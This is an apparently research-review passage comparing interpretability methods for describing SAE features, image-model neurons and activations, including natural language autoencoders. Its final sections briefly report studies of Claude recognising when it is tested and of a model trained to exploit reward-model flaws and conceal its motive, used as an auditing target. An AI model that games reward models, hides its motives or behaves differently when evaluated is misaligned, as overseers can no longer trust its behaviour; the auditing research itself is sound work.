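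The formal language may also make explanations shorter and more consistent. Semantic regexes had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for max-acts and 55 for the 2023 prompt. When the explainer was given different random samples of a feature's activating examples, it produced an identical semantic regex 33.6% of the time, versus 12.2% for the 2023 prompt and 0% for max-acts. Identical wording makes it easier to find features that do the same thing. But shorter texts are more likely to match exactly, and the methods with shorter explanations did match more often. A comparison with English explanations limited to a few words would show how much of the consistency comes from the formal language.

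The study also tested how well people can use the descriptions. Twenty-four AI experts read descriptions of GPT-2 features and wrote three phrases that should activate each feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. Unlike most tests of explanations, this one penalises descriptions that mislead readers about where a feature's boundary lies. Semantic regexes did as well as max-acts or better on nine of the 12 features. If the two formats were equally good and ties were impossible, semantic regexes would have a 7% chance of winning on at least nine features, so the result is weak evidence at most that they are better.

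The semantic regex grammar helped participants with a feature that activates on times followed by "p.m.". Every participant who saw the semantic regex included "p.m.", while one who read the English description left it out and wrote about the evening. The English description worked better for a feature that responds to days of the week in full sentences. The semantic regex led many participants to write a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly.

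### How well each design isolates its factor

Gur-Arieh and colleagues come closest to isolating the factor they name. They compare single-source descriptions of the same features, written by the same explainer and scored on the same two tests. The prompts differ, but a better prompt should raise a method's score on both tests, so it would not easily explain why descriptions based on activating text do better on one test and those based on output tokens do better on the other, as happens for Gemma's features and Llama's neurons. This argument does not extend to the combined descriptions, which scored higher on both tests and also had a different format.

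The main comparison in *Circuit Insights* does not isolate the effect of the explainer, because WeightLens also changes the evidence, adds a check against the model and leaves out the features it cannot describe. The comparison between WeightLens variants is much better controlled. Having GPT-4o-mini phrase the word lists changed clarity, responsiveness and purity by no more than 0.03 on average, although its prompt could also include tokens that the feature suppresses. An explainer therefore adds little for features with a checked list of words. This result is not evidence about features that depend on context, where finding the pattern is the hard part.

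*Semantic Regexes* does not isolate the effect of writing explanations as semantic regexes rather than in English. A matched experiment would show the explainer the same ten passages with the same words marked, and ask for a short English description in one condition and a semantic regex in the other. At the prices the researchers paid, generating new English descriptions for all the features in their main comparison would cost about a dollar, not counting the scoring.

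## Neurons in image models: fixed word lists against generated descriptions

Most early methods for explaining neurons in image models choose a label from a fixed list of words. Newer methods have a language model write the label, which can name something that isn't on a list. These methods need far more computing, so it matters whether their labels are more accurate. Three comparisons published between 2024 and 2026 had conflicting results, and they also used different word lists and metrics.

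A neuron in a convolutional image model gives a grid of numbers instead of one activation per token. The grid shows how strongly the neuron responds to each part of the picture, and studies usually average it to get one activation per image. The results below come mostly from late layers of ResNets, which are convolutional, and vision transformers (ViTs). Most of these networks learned to classify images from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, or Places365, a set of scenes in 365 classes.

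### Where the words come from

Network Dissection, from 2017, uses pictures in which people have labelled every pixel. It finds the label whose pixels overlap most with the regions that activate the neuron, measured by intersection over union. INVERT needs only class labels for whole images, and picks the class or group of classes that the neuron's activation best separates from the other images. CLIP-Dissect needs no labelled images. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, to find the word that best fits the images that activate the neuron most. It usually chooses from the 20,000 most common English words.

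*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) traces generated descriptions back to MILAN, a small network trained to caption a neuron's top images. Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) instead uses one ready-made model to caption the active regions of the top images and a ready-made language model to condense the captions into labels. MAIA is an agent that can look at top images, generate new ones and edit existing ones to test hypotheses about the neuron.

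*CoSy* (2024), a benchmark by Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, tests a label by generating pictures from it and checking whether they activate the neuron more than random photographs do. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT scored consistently well. Pictures generated from MILAN's descriptions often activated the neuron no more than random photographs did, so those descriptions are nearly useless. FALCON, which uses CLIP to match cropped images to existing captions, did just as badly.

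### How LINE searches for a label

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, reported better results for a method that starts from a word list and lets a language model add to it. LINE handles one neuron at a time:

1. It runs the network on 50 photographs from each ImageNet class and ranks the 1,000 class names by the neuron's average activation. The five best names and five random ones go on a scoreboard.
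2. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new label of one to three words.
3. SDXL, an image generator, draws five pictures of the label with varied lighting and camera angles.
4. The neuron's average activation on these pictures becomes the label's score, and the label joins the scoreboard.

Steps 2 to 4 run ten times. The language model then proposes a summary of the three best labels, and LINE returns the highest-scoring label. LINE also scores the ten starting names using generated pictures.

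For one neuron in a ResNet50 trained on Places365, the best starting names were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the second round, the language model tried "flat surface", which scored only 0.11. In the third, it proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46, and no later name scored higher. In three of the ten rounds, the model repeated names already on the scoreboard. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66. The neuron may also respond to something about pool tables, but the search focused on weights and gym equipment.

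Zaigrajew and colleagues present LINE as a way to find broad concepts that other methods miss, but its scoring rule favours narrow ones. If pictures of a broad category are a mixture of its members, their average activation can't exceed the average for the member that activates the neuron most. One ResNet18 neuron had an average activation of 4.79 on pictures of great grey owls, 4.29 on bald eagles and 3.13 on "bird of prey". LINE returned "great grey owl" and INVERT returned "bird of prey", which the bald eagle's score suggests is the better description.

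### What the language model adds

CoSy uses two metrics. AUC is the probability that a generated picture of the label activates the neuron more than a random photograph does. MAD, the mean activation difference, is

$$\mathrm{MAD}(t) = \frac{\mu(A_t) - \mu(A_{\mathrm{control}})}{\sigma(A_{\mathrm{control}})}$$

where $A_t$ holds the neuron's activations on generated pictures of label *t*, $A_{\mathrm{control}}$ holds its activations on random photographs, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation.

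The control photographs are the same for every label, so the label with the highest average activation on generated pictures also has the highest MAD. LINE maximises this same average, while CLIP-Dissect and INVERT choose labels by other criteria, so the benchmark suits LINE better than the other two.

Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore added a test without generated pictures. SigLIP, a newer model of the same type as CLIP, rates how well the label fits each real photograph. The score is the correlation between these ratings and the neuron's activations. The table gives averages over six networks, with 100 neurons from each.

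| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |
| LINE, starting names only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |

LINE has the highest average on all three metrics, but much of its lead doesn't come from the language model. The fourth row is a control in which LINE returns the best name on its starting scoreboard, before the language model has proposed anything. This control accounts for 0.06 of LINE's 0.11 lead over CLIP-Dissect on AUC, and for nearly all of its lead on correlation. On three of the six networks, the control had a higher correlation than the full method. On average, the language model wrote the winning label for only 25% of neurons, and the other 75% were labeled with an ImageNet class name.

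The control should also show how much LINE's way of choosing a name matters, because the paper says INVERT used the same list. But the INVERT labels in the paper include "leporid" (hares and rabbits) and "white goods", which name groups of ImageNet classes rather than single classes. INVERT may therefore have lost points on CoSy for choosing broader labels, some of which could be better descriptions.

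LINE's lead on correlation is also less certain because Zaigrajew and colleagues found a bug in DnD's code that affected the two transformers in the comparison, where DnD's correlations were 0.008 and 0.011. On the four ResNets, DnD averaged 0.058 and LINE 0.056. DnD describes neurons in a single pass, so there is no sign that LINE's repeated guessing improves correlation on these networks.

The researchers also used an image editor to remove the labelled object from photographs. When it removed a volcano or a steam train, the corresponding neuron's activation fell to nearly zero. In other cases the editor left the object in place or changed something else, which makes failures hard to interpret. The successes would be more convincing with a control that removes a different object from the same photograph, since any large edit might reduce the activation.

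### Class names on the rivals' lists

When Kopf and colleagues tested CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, they added the class names of ImageNet and Places365 to the methods' usual word lists. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that this raised both methods' scores. In their own comparison, they used the usual lists, which they considered fairer.

There is a good case for adding the class names to the word list. Late neurons in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes often respond to features that distinguish those classes, and many of the classes are too specialised for a list of common words. For one ResNet50 neuron, LINE answered "weimaraner", with an AUC of 0.99, and CLIP-Dissect answered "dogs", with 0.57. CLIP-Dissect could only choose from its 20,000 words, so if the breed was not among them, its low score reflects the list rather than how it matches words to neurons. Including the class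 names is also realistic, because people who examine a classifier usually know its classes, and the list doesn't show which name belongs to which neuron.

The argument against supplying a word list is that finding the right words is part of the task. A method that needs someone to supply them can't discover unexpected concepts, and discovering those is the main reason to generate descriptions. Class names also make the test easier for networks trained on those classes, and the gain may not carry over to a network whose training data is unknown. The problem is most obvious in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one class and the list contains every correct answer. Hidden neurons have no official answers, so for them the names only narrow the search.

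Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to LINE as much as to its rivals. In the published comparison, LINE starts from the ImageNet class names and usually returns one of them, while CLIP-Dissect has to do without them. A fair comparison should give every method the same list if the aim is to compare ways of choosing a label, or withhold the class names from all of them if the aim is to test discovery.

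The list seems to matter, though it probably doesn't explain LINE's whole lead. LINE's AUC was 0.07 and 0.10 above CLIP-Dissect's on the two ResNets trained on ImageNet, but only 0.04 and 0.05 above it on the two trained on Places365, where ImageNet names should be less useful. ImageNet names can even lead to a worse label, as they did for one neuron in a Places365 network. CLIP-Dissect labelled it "bathroom", with an AUC of 0.97. LINE's two best labels were "miniskirt" and "washbasin", and it returned "miniskirt", with an AUC of 0.88.

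Zaigrajew and colleagues also ran LINE with a random tenth of its starting names, on a separate sample of neurons. AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.06, and the language model wrote up to 58% of the winning labels. On the ImageNet ResNets and the two transformers, LINE still scored 0.04 to 0.15 above CLIP-Dissect's average in the main comparison, while on the Places365 networks the two scored about the same. The language model can therefore make up for many missing names, at least by CoSy's measure. Running CLIP-Dissect with the class names added to its 20,000 words would show directly how much of LINE's lead comes from the list.

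### When the same model explains and scores

Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, warn against using one model as both explainer and simulator, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Suppose a model confuses llamas with alpacas. It labels a llama neuron "alpaca", then simulates the neuron from that label and predicts high activations on pictures of llamas. The label therefore gets an excellent score, even though a person who read it would expect the wrong animal.

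Their remedy is to use different models for the two jobs. Their method, Linear Explanations, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For example, it describes one ResNet-50 neuron as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, plus further terms. In the version that needs no labelled images, one SigLIP model estimates which concepts each image contains, and a larger SigLIP model acts as simulator. The researchers also adjusted both models' outputs to match human labels on ImageNet. Using two models should remove errors that only one of them makes. But both are SigLIP models, so they may share some confusions, and a simulator from another family would be a stronger check.

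LINE raises the same concern with images instead of words, because LINE and CoSy both use SDXL. If SDXL draws a concept in an odd way that activates a neuron, LINE will choose that label and CoSy will score it highly. When Zaigrajew and colleagues replaced LINE's generator with FLUX, LINE's average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and its MAD from 3.71 to 3.41, while its correlation with SigLIP's ratings barely changed. LINE's average still exceeded every other method's, so the shared generator explains only a small part of its lead. LINE still has another advantage with FLUX, because it maximises the quantity CoSy measures.

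### Metrics that can't detect a narrow label

The sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues, which also exposed the bias of top-and-random sets, reveal another problem with CoSy's metrics. A sound metric should give a lower score both when the researchers double the correct labels at random and when they delete half of them. They counted a drop only if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passed only if its score dropped in more than 90% of cases in every test, both on real units and on simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

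Only five of the 18 metrics passed. The table lists those five and others used with image models, and shows how often each metric's score fell for real units. AUPRC summarises precision over all levels of recall.

| Metric | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
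| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| MAD, as in CoSy | 59.8% | 99.3% | misses narrow labels |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | misses narrow labels |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | misses broad labels |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | misses both |

A small example from the paper helps explain why MAD fails. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a "pet" neuron has an activation of 1 on the first three and 0 on the others. MAD in its general form is the average activation on pictures with the concept minus the average on pictures without it. The label "pet" scores 1 − 0 = 1, and "dog" scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 because the cat is among the four pictures without a dog, so MAD correctly ranks "pet" higher. But if we add 10,000 pictures without pets, the cat hardly affects the average, and "dog" scores 0.9999.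 Intersection over union gives "dog" 0.67 in both cases, because it ignores pictures that neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron.

CoSy's version can't lower the score this way, because it uses the same control photographs for every label. "Dog" and "pet" would score the same if pictures of both activated the neuron equally. If pictures of one breed activated it slightly more, the name of that breed would score higher. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, any evaluation that relies only on generated images has this weakness, because the prompt labels only the images it produced. A set of dog pictures can't show whether the neuron also fires on cats. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that both CoSy metrics fail the checks, which is one reason they added the correlation test.

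Passing the checks is necessary but not sufficient for a good metric, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons whose meaning they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. They measured how reliably each metric scored correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, while CoSy's AUC scored 0.76 and MAD 0.70. On this evidence, the correlations in LINE's results deserve more weight than its much larger lead on AUC and MAD.

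### Asking people about more than the top images

The top images that human raters usually see account for very little of a neuron's effect. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng switched off the neurons of a ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The top 15 of 50,000 images, the only ones MILAN uses, accounted for an average of 0.26% of a neuron's effect. The top 100 accounted for 1.5%, and the top tenth for only 31%.

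In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked raters which images contain the concept in the label, then correlated the answers with the neuron's activations over the whole dataset. Doing this directly would cost $600 for a single label, with three people judging each of 50,000 images at $0.004 per answer.

They reduced the number of images by choosing informative ones. SigLIP estimated which images contained the concept, and the researchers then drew images with probability

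$$q(x) = 0.8\, q_{\mathrm{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\, p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ gives every image an equal chance, and $q_{\mathrm{SigLIP}}(x)$ is higher for images that should contribute more to the correlation. They weighted each answer by $p(x)/q(x)$, so that images they had oversampled did not count for too much. This cut the number of images needed about thirteenfold.

Raters also make mistakes, an estimated 23% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, one rater with this error rate would correctly mark about 38 of those images and wrongly mark about 11,500 others. The researchers therefore combined three ratings per image with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 5%, three "yes" answers raise the probability to 66%. Two out of three raise it only to 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. Combining ratings with a prior cut the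 number of ratings to about a third.

Each label then needed 180 images and three raters, and cost $2.16. The researchers first used an automated test with SigLIP to choose five methods from a larger set. They excluded Network Dissection and MILAN, which did poorly. Network Dissection probably did poorly because its word list lacks the animal species that late ImageNet neurons often respond to. The main study covered 100 neurons in a ResNet-50 and 100 in a ViT, or 1,000 labels across the five methods, for $2,160. Linear Explanations could use only one concept per neuron.

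The researchers calculated the results with two kinds of prior. One gives every image the same 5% probability, so the final judgement depends only on the raters. The other uses SigLIP's estimate for each image. The table shows the average correlations.

| Method | ResNet-50, same prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT, same prior | ViT, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
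| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations, which chooses from a fixed set of concepts, came first in every column. CLIP-Dissect was second in three of the four. The two methods that use large language models never beat both of the simpler word-list methods. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests this is because they describe only the strongest activations and because the quality of their descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. They were also slower. Explaining the whole ResNet-50 layer would take about 255 hours with MAIA, compared with five minutes for CLIP-Dissect.

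The size of Linear Explanations' lead depends heavily on SigLIP. On the ViT, it led CLIP-Dissect by only 0.008 when every image had the same prior, a difference that could easily be chance. With the SigLIP prior, the lead was 0.088. A confident prior can outweigh the raters. If SigLIP gives a probability of 90% and two of three raters answer "no", the combined probability is still 73%. SigLIP also chose the concepts for Linear Explanations, so the explainer and scorer were again related, despite Oikarinen and Weng's earlier warning. The researchers favour the SigLIP prior because it was more accurate in their tests against known ImageNet labels. But those tests used labels from the known classes, so they would not reveal a bias towards labels that SigLIP had chosen itself.

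Linear Explanations has another advantage, similar to LINE's on CoSy. It selects concepts that predict activations over the whole range of images, and the study measures how well labels do this. This advantage is easier to defend than LINE's because correlation passes the sanity checks. Still, some of the same researchers developed both the method and the study, so an independent comparison would be useful.

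Stronger models might also generate better descriptions. MAIA used GPT-4o and DnD used Llama 3.1 8B, both far weaker than the models available in late 2026. The researchers add that such methods may do better on SAE features, which tend to respond to fewer unrelated things. No method did well in absolute terms, and the highest average correlation was 0.25.

The crowdsourced study did not include LINE, and the automated tests don't settle how it would have done. On the same layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, *Beyond Top Activations* reports SigLIP correlations of 0.190 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.187 for INVERT and 0.153 for DnD. Zaigrajew and colleagues report much lower values in the opposite order: 0.033, 0.048 and 0.066. They may have correlated activations with SigLIP's raw similarity scores without first converting these to probabilities, and the two studies ran DnD with different language models.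 At the crowdsourced study's prices, ratings for LINE's labels on the same 200 neurons would cost about $430.

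## Agents and activation readers against a plain prompt

MAIA did poorly in the crowdsourced study, although it can run its own experiments on a neuron. Researchers have built similar agents to study language models, and Goodfire has published agent-written descriptions. Other new methods, called activation readers here, translate a model's activations directly into text. Agents let a language model run experiments, and activation readers give it access to activations. To measure how much either addition helps, we have to compare the results with those from the same language model given an ordinary prompt.

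### An agent against a single prompt

The standard tool for describing SAE features is Delphi, an open-source library from EleutherAI, which uses a single prompt to explain each feature and scores the explanation by detection and fuzzing. For a 2026 LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne read Delphi's explanations of 50 features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described a feature's input when its effect on the output explains it better. Three were unclear or too long, and two were false.

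They then built an agent with tools for correcting these faults. It can look at weak activations as well as strong ones, see which output tokens a feature promotes, steer the model by changing the feature's activation, and score its own drafts. The most useful tool tests a hypothesis on new sentences. For example, the agent tried sentences about music videos on a feature that seemed to respond to "video" and found that the feature responds to recorded evidence instead.

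The agent and Delphi both used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write and score explanations. As a human reference, interpretability researchers wrote explanations using Neuronpedia, where they could also test prompts and steer the model. The table shows average scores on 27 features. The embedding test uses a small text-comparison model to check whether an explanation is closer in meaning to passages that activate the feature than to other passages.

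| Writer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The post's summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. The experts' figure is a detection score, while the other two are averages over all three tests. This makes the experts look worse than they were, although they still came last on every test.

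The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or about $6,400 to $27,900 for all 16,384 features in the dictionary. Its long runs used 60,000 to 350,000 tokens. Delphi's explainer needs far fewer, since the activating passages for one feature total 1,280 tokens in Paulo and colleagues' set-up. An agent that only matches Delphi's scores is therefore a poor choice for describing a whole dictionary, though it might be worth the money for a few important features.

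### What a tie can mean

The simplest reading is that the agent's explanations are about as good as Delphi's. But 27 features is a small sample. Suppose that each method's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across features. The correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.81, so the standard error of the average difference would be

$$\frac{10\sqrt{2(1-0.81)}}{\sqrt{27}} \approx 1.2$$

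Delphi's lead of 2.2 points would then be compatible with anything from no lead at all to one of nearly 5 points.

Another possibility is that the tests can't detect what the agent does better. They did separate the experts from Delphi by 16 points, so they can detect some differences. But the scores may reflect how easily Haiku can apply an explanation rather than how accurate it is. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. An expert wrote that the feature also fires on "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. If the expert was right about the extra phrases, Haiku did worse with the more complete explanation.

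Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that this happened often, because the experts tried to cover weak activations, which are more numerous and much noisier than strong ones. That can't be the only reason. One expert's description of grammatical words in unusual uses scored 30.5% on detection, although it had seemed accurate in manual tests. An explanation that was only confusing should push the score towards 50%. A score well below that means the scorer tended to choose the wrong passages, either because it misread the explanation or because the explanation was wrong about those passages. Giving the same explanations to a stronger scorer, or to other experts, would help show which.

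Explanations also get no credit in these tests for describing a feature's effect on the output. The agent had a steering tool for finding such effects but rarely used it, because the results did not raise its score. About 15% of the features were of this kind. For one of them, an expert's explanation that the feature anticipates a word related to applications scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output-based test would be a fairer way to judge what the steering tool adds.

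The researchers also suggest that all three methods are close to a ceiling because many SAE features have no short, accurate description. The experts' low scores don't support this, since a ceiling would stop good explanations from scoring higher but wouldn't lower their scores. A simple script that tried several ways of writing an explanation and kept the highest-scoring one also beat both Delphi and the agent, which is direct evidence against a ceiling.

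That script is also the right baseline for an agent that can see its own scores. On one feature, the agent reworded its explanation 45 times to gain 2%, without running any more experiments. If most of the gain comes from repeated attempts at the same score, the experiments add little. The agent did find better explanations for some features. For example, Delphi had attributed one feature to the word "on", but the agent found that it responds to nouns related to television. However, the researchers chose these features because Delphi had failed on them, and a second run of Delphi might also have improved on the first.

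In an experiment with 40 features of Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote labels from either the five passages that activated a feature most or an activation reader's descriptions of those passages. Both kinds of label scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing when tested on the next ten passages. In the embedding test, labels were closer to activating passages than to other passages by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, and about 40% of labels were closer to the other passages.

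When both methods score at the floor, a tie doesn't show that they are equally good, because shuffled explanations might have tied with them too. The split between evidence and test passages probably contributed to the low scores. For one feature, the top three passages were about selling goods on the website Redbubble, and the eighth was about an Indian bandit. The tie between Delphi and the agent is more informative because both scored well above chance.

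### Descriptions chosen by their scores

The same doubt about fit to the scorer applies to the neuron descriptions that Choi and colleagues published in 2024 at Transluce, a research lab, because their system kept whichever of 25 candidates did best in simulation. Suppose the candidates for a neuron are equally accurate, but the simulator works better with some wordings, so their scores have a standard deviation of 0.03. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 25 is on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it would add about 0.06. That is the Transluce descriptions' whole lead over human-written ones, 0.61 to 0.55. Testing on new passages would remove gains from luck but not this one, because the simulator would still work best with the same wordings.

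However, the gain probably doesn't come only from wording. In the input test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, where a different model used the descriptions, the Transluce ones still beat descriptions written in one pass by 4 points. This suggests that they describe what activates a neuron somewhat better than descriptions from a single prompt. The test did not include human descriptions, so it doesn't show whether the Transluce ones are better than those. A fairer human baseline would let people revise their descriptions after seeing the simulator's scores, or would use the best of several people's descriptions.

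### Natural language autoencoders

A neuron explanation describes one unit across many texts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes the whole activation vector at one token of one text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. They start with two copies of the subject model. One, the verbalizer, takes an activation vector *h* in place of a word and writes a description *z*. The other, the reconstructor, sees only *z* and tries to output the original vector. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

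$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output and $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation. The mean is the baseline, as it was in OpenAI's ablation scoring, so a score of 0 means that the description was no more useful than predicting the mean. The researchers first train both copies on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, which brings the score to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

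A high score doesn't show that the description is about the model's internal processing, because repeating the text would also help the reconstructor. The verbalizer can't copy the whole text, which is longer than its limit of 500 tokens, but a short quotation may be enough for a high score. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on only the last 12 tokens of the text. It scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations at 12 consecutive tokens.

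Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their descriptions on five tasks with known answers, and results improved during training. They say a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five. Researchers can therefore use the tasks to compare one NLA with another, but not to show that reading activations is better than reading the text.

A similar problem affects their work on whether Claude recognises when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that NLA descriptions indicated such recognition on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. A model that read only the text might also distinguish benchmark problems from conversations. A better control was to steer the model, which changes the activations without changing the prompt. When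 the researchers added a vector associated with being tested, more of the descriptions mentioned a test, and when they subtracted it, fewer did. This shows that NLA descriptions can reflect an idea added to the activations, but it is weaker evidence that the idea was present in the unsteered model.

Descriptions also contain many false claims about the text, so the researchers look for themes that recur across tokens instead of trusting details. The compute required limits how many tokens they can read. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. After training, an NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens.

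### A model that sees only the text

An earlier study by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, centres on the baseline missing from those tests. They call information "privileged" if it is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They tested two methods that predate NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without further training and lets the model complete a prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations.

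The questions came from tests that earlier work had used, such as naming a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For the control, Li and colleagues gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations. An answer counted as correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of question:

| Method | What the reader receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
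|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activation of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Plain prompt | Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the plain prompt on average, even though Patchscopes got one attempt per layer and was counted as correct if any attempt contained the answer. These questions therefore can't test whether LIT uses what the subject model knows, because a model can answer them just as well without it.

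The researchers then asked whether an activation reader could be answering questions by first reconstructing the text, which they call text inversion. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations, and gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model's average accuracy on the six kinds of question was 0.64, the same as LIT's. The activations therefore contain enough of the text to explain LIT's whole score.

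A harder test needs facts that the subject model knows and the activation reader doesn't. Li and colleagues invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, trained the subject model on their biographies, and ran it on text that didn't state the answers. When they assigned real foods and sports to the people at random, LIT got between 0% and 8% right, depending on the question. When the foods and sports were invented too, both methods scored zero on every question.

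They also did the reverse, training the reader but not the subject model on the invented facts. The subject model's activations should not have contained these facts, yet LIT gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time. Some of this could be guessing, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the higher figures suggest that the reader's answers came from its own training rather than from the activations.

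The zeros are harder to interpret because they could also mean that the facts weren't readable in the activations. In a related test, a linear probe trained directly on the subject model's activations got only 18% to 38% right, with at most ten possible answers. An activation reader is unlikely to do much better if the facts are barely present in the activations.

### Replies to the text-only objection

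Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on about a million examples of more varied tasks and repeated the test with invented people, using their own version of the data because the original was not public. On open models, the trained readers got about 14% right, compared with 5% for an untrained reader. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they got 35% right. The prompt contained only a person's name, and the readers had not been trained on the fine-tuned models, so at least some of the correct answers must have come from the activations. Accuracy was still low, possibly because the fine-tuned models had learned the facts only weakly. Those models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions.

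A stricter control keeps the text the same and changes only the subject model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three versions of one model, each with a different secret, received the same text, and an NLA trained on the original model gave a different answer for each. A reader that only rebuilt the text or relied on its own knowledge would have given the same answer each time.

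*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, which should remove much of what they share, including the text. NLA descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most models. On a second task, detecting whether fine-tuning had made a model misaligned, NLAs beat a baseline without access to activations but did not match the best existing methods for comparing two models.

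These results show that activation readers can report something that isn't in the text, but not how much of an ordinary description comes from the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) still lists text inversion among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate, and its changes to training improved capability only marginally.

The answer also depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was much more accurate from the document alone than Qwen was with either input. For someone with access to Opus, Qwen's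 activations add little on these questions.

Even the comparison within Qwen varies more than access to activations. Before reinforcement learning, the verbalizer learned from descriptions that another strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote after reading the text at 500,000 positions. Some of Qwen's improvement may therefore come from what the verbalizer learned from Sonnet about which details to describe. Qwen also received between 32 and 64 descriptions of each document. A closer control would train Qwen to write the same kind of description from the text, then have it answer using the same number of descriptions.

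### Finding a hidden motive and predicting ordinary behaviour

The auditing test in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper has a better baseline, because it gives the same agent different sets of tools. The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. It had learned about these flaws from documents about an invented research paper. It acted on 47 of the flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and concealed why. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the motive behind these habits.

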